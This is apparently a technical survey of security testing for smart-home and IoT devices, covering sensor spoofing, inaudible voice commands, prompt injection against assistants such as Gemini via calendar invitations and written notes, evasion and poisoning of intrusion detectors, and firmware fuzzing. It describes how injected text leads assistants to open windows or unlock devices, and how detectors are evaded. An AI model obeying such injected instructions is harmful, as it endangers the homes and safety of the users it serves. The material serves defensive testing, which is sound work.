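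Injecting false lidar points doesn't always fool driving software. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers injected points without tailoring them to the driving software Apollo, and never produced a false obstacle. A real car returns many more points, over a wider angle, than they could inject. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that shapes and times false points to mislead the software that works out a vehicle's position. It worked even in cities and buildings, where plentiful landmarks had often defeated earlier attacks. The paper also presents a defence that detects the attack by comparing lidar data with readings from the vehicle's motion sensors.

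A defence that compares sensors also needs testing when there is no attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to hide objects from lidar or make it detect false ones. It points out that lidar and cameras can also disagree without an attack, for example in low light. An attacker could easily stop a car that brakes at every disagreement, but a car that ignores disagreements would be easy to deceive.

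Motion sensors are vulnerable to sound. An accelerometer or gyroscope contains a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right frequency shakes it, adding a false component to the measured motion. If a factory's vibration sensor takes 1,000 readings per second, a 5,000-hertz tone completes exactly five cycles between readings. Every reading falls at the same point in the cycle, so the sound looks like a constant acceleration. A 5,001-hertz tone looks like a slow movement that repeats once a second. *Siren Song* (2025) used sound to manipulate the accelerometers in virtual-reality headsets. *Banshee* (2026) aimed sound at the gyroscope that steadies a drone's camera, but the direction in which the camera turned depended partly on timing that the attacker could not know.

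In the basic test, which is easy to run, the tester keeps the device still, plays tones of rising frequency and checks whether its readings change. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks that use signals a sensor isn't meant to measure, recommends this sweep for parts that researchers haven't yet examined. It also finds that sound attacks typically have a short range and need bulky, expensive equipment, so they are less of a threat to a fenced factory than to a device on a public street.

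Microphones can pick up commands that people can't hear. An attacker uses the command, m(t), to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, usually between 16 and 40 kilohertz. *MetaGuardian* (2025) explains that the microphone's amplifier is slightly nonlinear, so its output contains a little of the square of its input. Squaring (1 + m(t))·cos(ωt) produces a copy of m(t) at its original, audible frequencies. The assistant then receives what sounds like a spoken command.

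*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) tested inaudible commands on commercial assistants, including Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and reached more than four metres in four scenarios. The team defined the range by a success rate of at least 50%, so up to half of the attempts at that distance may fail. This failure rate would do little to protect a voice-controlled lock, because five independent attempts at 50% have a 97% chance of at least one success. *Light Commands* (2020) described a longer-range attack in which laser light that varies with a recorded voice can make a microphone produce the same signal as speech. The attack worked from more than 100 metres away and through clear windows.

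### Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

An assistant built on a language model may also act on ordinary text from strangers. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested this attack, called prompt injection, on Google's Gemini assistants, using their own accounts and homes. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which the assistant read when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user's next routine reply, the assistant opened a window or turned on a boiler or the lights.

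Google had divided the assistant into separate agents for the calendar, the home and other services, and no agent could start another. But each agent passed its output to a central model that could start any of them. The calendar agent's output contained the attacker's instructions, and the central model followed them.

The paper describes 14 attack scenarios, including some against email and video calls. The researchers rated each one with a method adapted from a car-security standard, scoring likelihood as the average of six factors, each from 0 to 3, such as the equipment and skill an attacker needs. Most scenarios scored 2.5 for likelihood, which counts as very likely, because an attacker needs only a laptop, some computing skill and the victim's email address. The researchers rated ten of the 14 scenarios high risk or worse, and they rated opening the window critical. The demonstrations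 show that the attacks can work, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. In June it announced that it had added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers to detect hidden instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations in its own tests. The researchers estimated, without retesting, that similar defences would lower the likelihood score to 1.2 and the risk of the window attack to medium.

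Attackers can use written notes as well as digital invitations, which matters for a doorbell that reads messages from visitors. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested 20 kinds of note on robots controlled by three models. Over 5,670 trials, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 29.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% against Qwen3-VL-32B. When the models' written reasoning mentioned the note, GPT-4o obeyed it 76.7% of the time and Qwen 20.7%. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in its own physical tests, which varied light, blur, angle and distance up to five metres. Longer distances required larger writing.

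Attackers can also use spoken instructions against a voice assistant. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) describes a benchmark that plays hidden commands while the user is talking to the assistant. It covers ten attack methods in eight scenarios.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and met a concealment condition. The competitors could see the whole conversation, which someone who sends an invitation can't do. Still, even 0.5% is a high rate if attackers can keep trying, since 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on 44% to 81% of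 the other models they were tried on, so a small team can start its testing with those attacks.

### Measuring what an assistant does

An assistant that refuses every request blocks attackers but is useless to its owner. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore recommends reporting attack results with task performance, the model version and its permissions. A tester should count the unwanted actions taken, the genuine requests completed and the times the assistant asked for confirmation.

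Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured all three in *PromptShield Home*. They acted out and filmed 17 scenes in a home, such as a television character speaking a command, a yoga pose that resembles a fall, and a real fall. The right response was to do nothing in 14 of the scenes (or, in one of those, perhaps to ask) and to act in the other three.

| System | Unwanted actions (of 14) | Needed actions taken (of 3) | Asked the user (of 17) |
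|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on keywords and poses | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model with transcript | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Two models and a judge | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Blocking every action would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes (82%), and no system beat that. Every model-based system missed the real fall. The rules are listed as catching it, but Zhang and colleagues assumed what such rules would do instead of running a real detector.

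Only three scenes called for action, so a system that acted in none of them could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. The scoring also counts a question as a failure to act, although the owner may want the system to ask before opening a lock. The audio-visual model's questions were less useful than such a check, since its decision changed in 16 of the 17 scenes when the team repeated the test with different random seeds.

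Larger benchmarks mostly test assistants without an attacker, which gives a baseline. *SMH-Bench* (2026) runs the assistant's actions in a simulated home and checks whether the right devices changed, whether the others stayed unchanged, and whether the assistant asked for clarification when needed. Checking the devices is better than reading the assistant's reply, which may describe an action that never happened. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) uses an older benchmark, HomeBench. The best model had completed only 38% of HomeBench's hardest tasks, which mix valid and invalid instructions for several devices. An assistant that fails that often may also fail to carry out an attacker's request, and a tester could mistake this for security.

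### A physical test plan for the doorbell

Each doorbell trial should use the finished product and consist of one complete approach from the street to the door. The doorbell passes if the owner's phone receives a person alert before the visitor touches the button. Such a trial tests the lens, the model, the number of pictures the firmware takes and the notification.

Ten volunteers of different heights and builds each walk two paths, one straight up the middle and one close to the wall, in daylight, at dusk and at night. That makes 60 approaches for each of four outfits:

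| Outfit | Reason | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | Baseline | No misses in 60 |
| Blank card, 24 cm square, on the chest | Control for the patch | No misses in 60 |
| Hood and umbrella | A disguise that needs no knowledge of the model | No misses in 60 |
| Printed patch of the same size | Strongest attack, made with EOT on the maker's own detector | At most 6 misses in 60 |

If the doorbell missed 5% of visitors, the chance of no misses in n independent approaches would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. No misses in 60 approaches would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the doorbell misses fewer than 5% of visitors under this mix of conditions. Six misses in 60 would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 19%. That mark is looser because few burglars will make such a patch, and a maker of doorbells for banks might choose a stricter one. The maker should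 set all the marks before the first trial.

These limits apply to each outfit as a whole. Ten successes at night on one path rule out only a miss rate above 26% for that combination, so the maker should retest any combination that produces a miss.

The 240 approaches take eight hours at two minutes each. The 80 at dusk take five or six evenings if the right light lasts half an hour. Volunteers should change outfits within each session, so that a darker evening doesn't affect only one outfit. To test for false alarms, the tester moves a life-size photograph of a person along the path another 60 times and counts the alerts. The maker can set the limit on false alarms based on the energy each alert uses.

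If the doorbell can open the lock and accepts voice commands or reads notes, it needs a further test. The tester makes 300 hostile attempts, using notes, recorded speech and ultrasound, and mixes in 100 genuine requests from the owner. The doorbell passes if the lock never opens for an attacker and at least 95 of the genuine requests succeed. The tester should also report how often the doorbell asked for confirmation.

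Even if 300 attempts all fail to open the lock, the true success rate could still be almost 1%, which is too high for a front door that anyone can approach repeatedly. The maker should therefore require the owner to confirm every unlocking on the phone, and enforce this in ordinary code outside the language model. The tester can check that code directly by sending it an unlock command, as an attacker who controlled the model would, and confirming that the lock stays shut.

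## How are intrusion detectors tested with traffic an attacker could send?

An attacker sends packets, and a program called a flow exporter turns them into the features that the intrusion detector's model uses. The attacker can't set those features directly, so a realistic test has to alter packets, or alter features only in ways that real packets could produce.

### From packets to features

Suppose a hacked camera sends five packets of 100 bytes each, at 0, 1, 3, 4 and 10 milliseconds. The exporter summarises them in one row: 5 packets, 500 bytes, a duration of 10 milliseconds, a shortest gap of 1 millisecond, a longest gap of 6 milliseconds, and a rate of 500 packets per second. An attack such as PGD can change each of these numbers independently. It may raise the packet count to 8 without changing the rate or duration, but no set of packets fits that row, because 8 packets in 10 milliseconds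 is a rate of 800 per second.

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort features by how much control an attacker has over them. The attacker directly controls a flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Other features, such as packets per second, follow from those. The attacker can't directly set how many packets come back. (The paper also counts the source port as fixed, although a sender can often choose it.)

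Standard attacks often ignore the links between a flow's features. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven of these attacks on NSL-KDD, an older data set without IoT traffic. They then checked the altered flows against simple rules, such as that each flow has exactly one protocol and uses a service that runs on it. Up to 80.3% of the altered flows broke a rule. When the team discarded those flows, the measured severity of most attacks fell by 52% to 99.8%.

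That fall doesn't show that the detectors were safe, because a real attacker would search among the flows that obey the rules instead of discarding the ones that don't. Four of the attacks produced no valid flows against a convolutional network. The paper takes this as a sign that complex models are more robust, but the attacks may have failed because they didn't limit their search to valid flows.

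### Validity and coherence

*Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) sets out two conditions for a realistic test. An altered flow must have *validity*, meaning it could exist on a network, and *coherence*, meaning it would still serve the attack's purpose.

Both conditions apply to the gaps between packets. If an attack raises the shortest gap in the example above to 8 milliseconds and leaves the longest at 6, the flow is invalid, because the shortest gap can't exceed the longest. A flood might send a request every millisecond to overload a server. Stretching every gap to one second gives a valid flow, but one request per second wouldn't overload the server. A detector is right to label this flow benign, so a test shouldn't count it as a successful attack.

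To enforce coherence, Vitorino and colleagues keep the shortest gap below the highest value recorded for that kind of flood. The rule is easy to automate, but it applies to one flow at a time. If a thousand hacked cameras each send one request per second, each camera's flow looks harmless, but the target receives 1,000 requests per second. For a distributed attack, the tester has to check the combined traffic.

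*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes a broader set of conditions from earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues. The attacker must be able to make the change, the attack must still work, the change must survive the detector's preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Changing one feature also affects others, which a test on features alone can miss.

### Attacking four detectors within the rules

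Vitorino and colleagues turned their two conditions into a procedure that a small team can copy:

1. Split the recorded flows into a training set (70%) and a holdout set (30%).
2. Copy each malicious training flow, alter the copy once within the rules, and add it to a second version of the training set.
3. Train one model on the ordinary training set and another on the enlarged one.
4. Attack each model separately. Alter the malicious holdout flows, look only at the labels the model returns, and stop when every flow fools it or after 30 attempts.
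5. Compare each model's results on the ordinary and the altered holdout flows.

The attack tool A2PM learns which values and combinations of values occur in each kind of attack and keeps its changes within them. Researchers used it to test four models: a random forest; XGBoost and LightGBM, which build decision trees one after another, each correcting earlier errors; and an isolation forest, which looks for flows that random splits quickly separate from the rest. The flows came from IoT-23, which records malware on real devices, and Bot-IoT, which records botnets in a test bed.

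On IoT-23, all four models detected more than 99% of unaltered attacks. The table shows the main results under attack for models with ordinary training. In the last two columns, the attacker tries to get either any wrong label or specifically the label "benign".

| Data set and task | Model | Accuracy, any wrong label | Accuracy, "benign" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-23, attack or benign | XGBoost (the lowest of the four) | 68.35% | 68.35% |
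| IoT-23, name the attack | LightGBM | 32.11% | 57.78% |
| Bot-IoT, attack or benign | LightGBM | 26.04% | 26.04% |
| Bot-IoT, attack or benign | Isolation forest | 34.31% | 34.31% |
| Bot-IoT, name the attack | Random forest | About 65% | 87.50% |
| Bot-IoT, name the attack | XGBoost | About 65% | 97.14% |

The last column matters most to an operator, because a detector that labels a flood as a scan still raises an alarm. XGBoost classified fewer than 3% of the altered Bot-IoT attacks as harmless.

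The random forest lost the least accuracy when it only had to separate attacks from benign traffic, whereas the accuracy of the one Raj and colleagues tested collapsed. The choice of features may again explain the difference, since 34 of the 42 features on IoT-23 were categorical, which leaves less room for tiny changes.

Training on the altered copies helped a lot. On Bot-IoT, every model except the isolation forest then detected more than 97% of the altered attacks in the two-class task. On IoT-23, the isolation forest's score stayed at 99.98% throughout the attack.

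These accuracies cover malicious flows only. Vitorino and colleagues had good reason to exclude benign flows, which make up 46% of IoT-23, because a detector that missed every altered attack could still have scored 46% overall. However, a model that flagged all traffic would score 100% on their measure, and they give no false-alarm rates. Bot-IoT has too few benign flows to estimate such a rate precisely, with only 477 among 668,522 and about 143 in the holdout set. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on those 143 flows, its true rate could be 2%, or 2,000 false alarms per 100,000 benign flows.

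### Evading a detector the attacker has never queried

The attack in step 4 can query the detector for a label up to 30 times per flow. Outsiders usually can't do that, so Debicha and colleagues designed an attack that never queries its target. The attacker builds a similar network, records traffic on it, trains a substitute detector, and alters malicious flows until the substitute classifies them as benign. The attacker then sends these flows to the real detector.

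The method moves each flow towards the average benign flow. If x₀ is the malicious flow's value for a feature, M the benign average and d the distance between the whole flow and the average benign one, the value tried in round t is

x = Project[x₀ + c · t · d · sign(M − x₀)]

where c sets the step size and Project pulls the result back into the permitted range. Suppose the attacker alters only the duration, c is 0.1, the flood lasts 0.5 seconds and benign flows last 2.5 seconds on average. The program tries 0.7 seconds, then 0.9, and so on for up to ten rounds. In each round it tries all seven combinations of three features: duration, packets sent and bytes sent. An attacker could make these changes by delaying packets, adding extra ones or padding their contents.

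Before the attack, all the models scored above 90% on precision, recall and F1. Afterwards, XGBoost's detection rate for distributed floods dropped from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on another data set, ToN-IoT. Every model's detection rate for backdoor attacks fell from over 90% to under 10%. Averaged over the substitutes the attacker might use, the four detectors caught between 49% and 64% of the altered traffic.

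Debicha and colleagues gave the attacker in this experiment an unusual advantage. They split each data set in half and gave the attacker one half, so the substitute model learned from the same devices, network and attacks as the target. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* points out that attacks of this kind need training data representative of the victim's network. Hakim and colleagues' detectors did badly on networks they hadn't trained on, so a substitute built from public information might imitate the target much less well.

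It is also unclear whether the altered floods could still take down a server. The paper calls its changes subtle because floods on ToN-IoT became only 0.32 to 1.05 seconds longer on average, but a tester can't judge the effect from the added time alone. If a flood sends 1,000 packets in 0.1 seconds, adding one second cuts its rate from 10,000 packets per second to about 900.

To defend the main detector, the team placed 13 small detectors in front of it, each checking one feature for signs of tampering. With the better of two ways to combine their votes, the average detection rate rose from about 55% to 69%. The small detectors were trained on traffic altered by the same method, so the gain against a different method could be smaller.

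### Do the changes survive as packets?

A feature-level test can obey every rule and still fail when its result is turned into traffic. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) observed this in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, using recordings from real cameras, speakers and televisions. They used PANDA, an existing attack that writes each packet as a row of 235 bits, stacks 235 packets into a black-and-white image, and applies FGSM to the 32 columns that hold the time since the previous packet.

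The altered images clearly shifted the detector's error score in memory, but the score returned almost to its original value when the researchers saved the images as packets and read them back. They attribute this to the saved file, which rounds times to whole microseconds and requires timestamps to move forward. The size of the change probably contributed too, because with their chosen ε of 0.5, FGSM turns a 0 or a 1 into 0.5, which a bit in a packet cannot represent.

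This also affects the two defences in the paper. One caught 99.7% of the altered pictures, but it examined them in memory, where half-bits may have made them easier to detect. The other examined the saved packets and caught 98.6%, although most of those no longer had the property that made them dangerous.

A team can check its results by writing the altered flows out as packets, running them through the flow exporter the product uses, and counting how many flows still evade the detector. It can then replay those packets on an isolated network with a real target and check whether the attack still works, for example whether the server stops responding. Only flows that pass both checks should count as successes for the attacker.

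### Training on the attack used in the test

Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, report one of the largest gains from adversarial training. They trained XGBoost to recognise nine kinds of attack and benign traffic in a data set of 13 million flows. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 39.4%. After they added FGSM-altered flows to the training data, accuracy under FGSM was 94.6%, close to the model's accuracy of about 95% on unaltered flows.

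The result shows that the model learned to handle FGSM as this team ran it, possibly by recognising the alteration. Suppose a feature is 1 if a flow uses TCP and 0 if it doesn't, and FGSM shifts it by 0.05. In real traffic this feature is never 0.05 or 0.95, so a decision tree can single out the altered flows with one or two thresholds and learn their labels separately. An attacker who changes only packet timing doesn't produce these impossible values, so the training may give no protection.

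*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) provides direct evidence that attacks leave traces of this kind. Its model, trained to identify which of eight attacks had altered a flow, had an F1 score of 1.00 for FGSM, PGD and two others.

Gurung and colleagues also leave out details needed to judge the result. They give no value for ε and don't explain how they ran FGSM on XGBoost, whose trees have no gradient. They also don't say whether they made new flows to attack the retrained model or reused those made to fool the old one. Despite its overall accuracy, the retrained model correctly labelled only 28% of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which someone secretly relays traffic between two devices.

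Results are worse in tests with several attacks. Alatawi retrained 15 detectors on flows altered by all eight attacks. On average, FGSM then succeeded 3% of the time and PGD 5%, but ZOO, which estimates gradients from a model's outputs, succeeded 44% of the time, and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack 39%. So training on an attack doesn't guarantee protection even against that attack. Against an ensemble of retrained models, ZOO succeeded 27% of the time and the other attacks never succeeded. But Alatawi prepared every altered flow against one separate neural network, never attacked the ensemble directly, and changed only features.

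In *SAGE*, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) tested a PGD-trained detector on a general network data set. Its F1 was 89% on unaltered traffic, 83% under FGSM, 74% under PGD and 37% under DeepFool. DeepFool has no fixed limit on how much it alters the traffic, so larger changes may explain part of the gap. The paper's test design is worth copying. The team tuned its defence on attacks with ε = 0.1 and tested it at 0.01, 0.2 and 0.3, then repeated the process with up to three kinds of attack left out of the tuning.

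A developer who has trained a detector on attacks should therefore generate new attacks against the finished model, using at least one method and several strengths that the training didn't include. One of the methods should obey the validity and coherence rules. Vitorino and colleagues warn that training on impossible flows can teach a model patterns that never occur and make it worse on ordinary traffic. The developer should therefore also measure false alarms, if possible on a recording from another network.

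### Poisoned training data

Intrusion detectors need retraining as networks change, which gives attackers repeated chances to poison them. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* distinguishes attackers who can add training data, those who can change existing data, and those who can tamper with the learning program. Adding data is often the easiest, because anyone who can send traffic to the network can add to the training data of a detector that learns from live traffic.

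Suppose a detector flags any device that sends more than 1.5 times as much traffic as it did the week before. An attacker who raises a hacked camera's traffic by 40% a week never sets off an alarm. After ten weeks, the camera sends about 29 times as much traffic as at the start.

*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to poison training data, using three IoT data sets and four models: a random forest, gradient-boosted trees, logistic regression and a deep neural network.

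| Technique | What the attacker does | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Gives flows the wrong label | Accuracy falls by up to 40%, the worst result |
| Outlier injection | Adds extreme or noisy values | Large losses for logistic regression and the neural network on one data set |
| Feature impersonation | Makes malicious flows resemble benign ones | Sharp losses for the same two models on that data set, little effect on the other two |
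| Synthetic outliers | Adds invented, abnormal flows | Mild losses, mainly for logistic regression |

The two tree-based models held up better than the others throughout, which is useful when choosing a model. But the size of the losses means little, because the paper doesn't state what share of the data the team poisoned. A 40% loss would be alarming if the attacker had changed 1% of the labels, but unsurprising if it were half. The paper also doesn't state whether the test labels were flipped along with the training labels, which matters because even a perfect detector would score only 80% if 20% of the test labels were wrong.

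A developer should poison a copy of the training data at several rates, such as 1%, 5% and 20%, keep the test data clean, and plot accuracy against the rate. Random label flipping is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice. A careful attacker might instead mislabel only flows that use one unusual port, so that the detector later ignores any attack through that port. If 500 of 100,000 training flows are mislabeled this way, the poisoning rate is 0.5% and overall accuracy may not change. The developer should therefore also count how many attacks through that port go undetected.

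### When devices train the model together

In federated learning, each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a server, which averages them into the next version. Private traffic stays in the home, but the server can't inspect the data behind an update. Wulnye and colleagues call federated learning especially vulnerable because compromised devices can pass harmful updates on to all the others.

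With a plain average, a single device can reverse an update to the shared model. Suppose 99 honest devices each submit a change that raises one of the model's parameters by 0.01, and a hacked device submits one that lowers it by 2.99. The average is (0.99 − 2.99)/100 = −0.02, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction by twice the amount each honest device submitted.

The server can limit each device's change, say to 0.02 either way. The average is then (0.99 − 0.02)/100 = 0.0097, so the attacker has almost no effect. An attacker needs more than a third of the devices to reverse the direction under this limit, or more than half if the server takes the median instead of the average. Such shares are more plausible among IoT devices than among servers because botnets can contain thousands of identical cameras.

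Both defences can also suppress updates from honest devices. If only one factory has suffered a new kind of attack, its update will differ from the others, and the server may ignore the most useful information. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, which protects privacy but prevents checks on individual devices.

A developer can test all this on one computer by simulating 100 devices and making 1, then 10, then 34 of them hostile. Some hostile devices should send huge changes to the shared model, and others should send small changes that stay within the limit and plant a trigger over many rounds. The developer should also repeat the test with one honest device that has unusual traffic and check whether the shared model learns from it.

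### Testing an update before accepting it

Whether an update comes from retraining or from thousands of devices, the maker should compare the updated model with the current one on a locked set of labelled flows that no customer or device can add to. Missed attacks barely change overall accuracy, so the maker should compare the two models attack by attack. Suppose the updated model misses 30 attacks that the current one catches, but catches 10 that the current one misses. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 450 comparisons, so the maker should find out what those 30 attacks have in common.

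| Test | Reject the update if |
|---|---|
| Run both models on the locked set, one kind of attack at a time | The new model clearly misses more attacks of any kind |
| Run both on recent benign traffic that someone has checked | False alarms exceed what the operator can handle |
| Take known attacks and vary the port, packet size and timing one at a time | One particular value makes many attacks look benign |
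| Attack the new model within the validity and coherence rules | It detects clearly less than the current model does |
| Compare it with the first released version as well as the latest | Many small losses have added up |

Only the last comparison would catch the camera whose traffic grew by 40% a week, because each update differs only slightly from the one before.

The maker should also test its checks. A colleague secretly prepares ten updates, five of them poisoned in different ways and at different rates, and the team runs its normal checks on all ten. If a poisoned update passes, the team adds a check that would have caught it. If a clean update fails, the limits are too strict, and people under pressure to ship will start to ignore them.

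## How are firmware and network protocols tested?

An attacker who takes control of the doorbell can change the firmware to ignore the detector's output, or send the lock a command to open, without having to fool the detector. The owner would get no alert even if the detector's robust accuracy were 100%. Makers therefore have to test the software around the model too, especially the parts that handle data from outside, such as radio packets, app commands and updates.

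### Five tests, from the cheapest up

| Test | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists every third-party component with its version and looks it up in databases of known flaws | Unreported flaws, and flaws in the maker's own code |
| Static analysis | Uses a program that reads the code without running it, for example to trace text from a web request to a dangerous command | Faults that depend on timing or hardware |
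| Password and update checks | Searches the firmware for fixed passwords and keys, then tries to install an altered update and an old version with a known flaw | Most programming errors |
| Fuzzing | Feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail | Flaws that cause no visible failure |
| Penetration test | Attacks the finished product by hand, as a skilled intruder would | Whatever the testers have no time for |

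Cheap tests would have caught several flaws in products already on sale, such as fixed passwords and decades-old components. Penetration testing comes last because expert time is expensive and a simple search can find a fixed password in minutes. Experts are more useful for combining flaws into an attack, as the researchers who took over the Dropcam did.

Language models can do some of the less demanding work. Attackers already use them to look for old weaknesses, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, built FirmHive to do the same for defenders. One agent (a language model that can run tools) divides a firmware image into folders, files and functions, and starts further agents to examine them. On average, FirmHive took 0.6 hours per image to look for fixed passwords and keys, 1.4 hours to list the components and 2.3 hours to search for exploitable flaws.

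That last search produced 1,802 alerts on a widely used collection of firmware, compared with 1,109 from the better of two conventional tools. The team checked 200 alerts that FirmHive had marked as genuine and confirmed 142 (71%). They also checked 100 that it had dismissed and found that 26 were real, so a maker has reason to keep those alerts too. An alert counted as real even if the attacker needed a Wi-Fi connection and a valid login, which a burglar at the door wouldn't have.

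### How fuzzing works

In coverage-guided fuzzing, the fuzzer records which parts of a program have run and uses that record to choose what to try next:

1. Start with a few valid inputs, such as a recorded command from the phone app.
2. Pick one and change it at random, for instance by flipping bits, deleting bytes or inserting a very large number.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which pieces of code it executes.
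4. Keep the input for further changes if it reached new code. Otherwise discard it.
5. If the program crashed or hung, save the input for a developer to examine.
6. Go back to step 2.

Step 4 makes the search much faster. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser et al., 2026) describes a program that runs an important piece of code only after receiving the command "settime". A fuzzer that guessed all seven bytes at once would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ tries, or more than two million years at 1,000 tries a second. Suppose instead the program checks one letter at a time and each correct letter leads to new code. If the fuzzer changes the right byte each time, it needs about 256 tries per letter, or about 1,800 in all.

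### Why microcontrollers are harder to fuzz

On an ordinary computer, a program requests input from the operating system, so a fuzzer can supply each test input exactly when the program requests it. A microcontroller gets its input from peripherals, the circuits that connect the processor to a radio, a sensor or a cable. When a byte arrives, the peripheral sends an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause the main program and run a short routine. The routine stores the byte in a small buffer, which the main program reads later.

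Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Starving or Stuffing Me* that fuzzers waste many tests by delivering input at the wrong time or in the wrong amount. Suppose a program's buffer holds 64 bytes and the program waits for a message of at least 20. If the fuzzer delivers 1,000 bytes at once, all but the last 64 are lost before the program reads them. If it delivers only 10, the program keeps waiting. The team's tool delivers input when the program checks for it, in amounts that the buffer can hold. This raised median code coverage, the share of the code that ran, by up to 115% compared with the fuzzer Fuzzware's usual timing, and helped find five new bugs.

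Memory errors are also hard to notice. Suppose the doorbell's firmware reserves 32 bytes for the name of a Wi-Fi network and stores the detector's alert threshold in the next four. A malformed packet with a 36-byte name overwrites the threshold. The doorbell keeps running, but if the new threshold is above 1, no visitor can set off an alert. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would not flag that packet.

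On an ordinary computer, developers catch memory errors with a sanitizer, a compiler option that adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program at the first invalid one. Firmware fuzzers usually have no sanitizer. Many microcontrollers also lack the memory protection that lets an operating system stop a program when it accesses memory outside its own. A memory error may therefore cause a crash much later or not at all.

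### On the device or in an emulator?

A tester can avoid the device's limits by rehosting, which means running its firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor on an ordinary computer. A hybrid method also runs the firmware in an emulator but forwards each peripheral access to the real device. Firmware researchers often call this hybrid method hardware-in-the-loop fuzzing, although the name also covers tests in which the real device runs everything.

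| Method | Speed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| On the device | Slow, and each parallel test needs another device | Real behaviour, but the tester sees little of what happens inside |
| Hybrid | The emulator and the device lose time keeping in step | Real peripherals, with altered timing |
| Rehosting | One server can run many copies at once | Depends on how well the emulator imitates the peripherals |

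An emulator that imitates hardware inaccurately can cause false crashes. Duong and colleagues describe a USB circuit that never reports more bytes than its buffer can hold, so the firmware doesn't check the number. In an emulator, the fuzzer can make the circuit report any number, and the firmware then copies too much data and crashes. That crash can't happen on the real device unless the maker later switches to a chip without the same limit.

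### Rehosting on 4,571 real firmware samples

*SoK*, a September 2026 review by Li, Wang and colleagues (not the sensor-attack review of the same title), measured how well rehosting works on products. It covers 24 tools, and the team ran about half of them, leaving out those that didn't work reliably or that need source code, hardware manuals or other information outsiders usually lack. The 4,571 samples were programs for ARM Cortex-M, a common family of microcontroller processors, and came from companion phone apps and other public sources.

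Almost half of the samples failed before emulation began, because the best available tool couldn't find a plausible address at which to load them. Many others failed as soon as they started. At least one tool could fuzz 1,580 samples (34.5%), and in one-hour runs the fuzzers reached only about 10% of the code on average. Longer runs would probably reach more, but they wouldn't overcome every obstacle. One device waits 1.5 seconds at start-up by running a counting loop, which executes about 4.5 million blocks of code, and two of the fuzzers stop after 3 million blocks, before the wait ends.

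Depending on the fuzzer, 35% to 45% of the samples it could run crashed. The team picked 100 crashes at random from runs that had covered at least 10% of the code. A diagnosis tool suggested causes for 98 of them, and manual checks showed that all 98 were false crashes caused by emulation errors.

None of the 98 crashes was a real bug, but the share of crashes that are real bugs could still be as high as 3%. Fuzzware alone produced about 212,000 crash reports, so thousands of them could be genuine, though many would be duplicates. There are too many reports to find the genuine ones by checking each report individually.

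### Testing fuzzers on bugs that researchers already know

Duong and colleagues ran nine fuzzers on a benchmark of 61 programs with known bugs, giving each fuzzer ten 24-hour runs per program, except for a few fuzzer-program combinations that didn't work. For each bug, they wrote a short check on the emulator's memory and registers. They then replayed the inputs each fuzzer had saved and recorded which bugs those inputs triggered, including bugs that caused no crash.

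The fuzzers triggered 181 of 295 bugs, counting a bug again when it appeared in more than one test set. They triggered 127 of 174 (73%) in programs that researchers had simplified to remove common obstacles, such as long delays and complicated peripherals. With the obstacles left in, they triggered 50 of 117 (43%). The remaining four bugs were in a small test set for two specialised fuzzers, which triggered all four.

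These results look much better than those on the 4,571 samples, even though three of the main fuzzers were the same. Duong's team gave the fuzzers a memory map for each program and chose programs that earlier researchers had already managed to fuzz. The difference in results suggests that much of the failure on unknown firmware comes from missing information about the device, but the easier programs must explain some of the difference.

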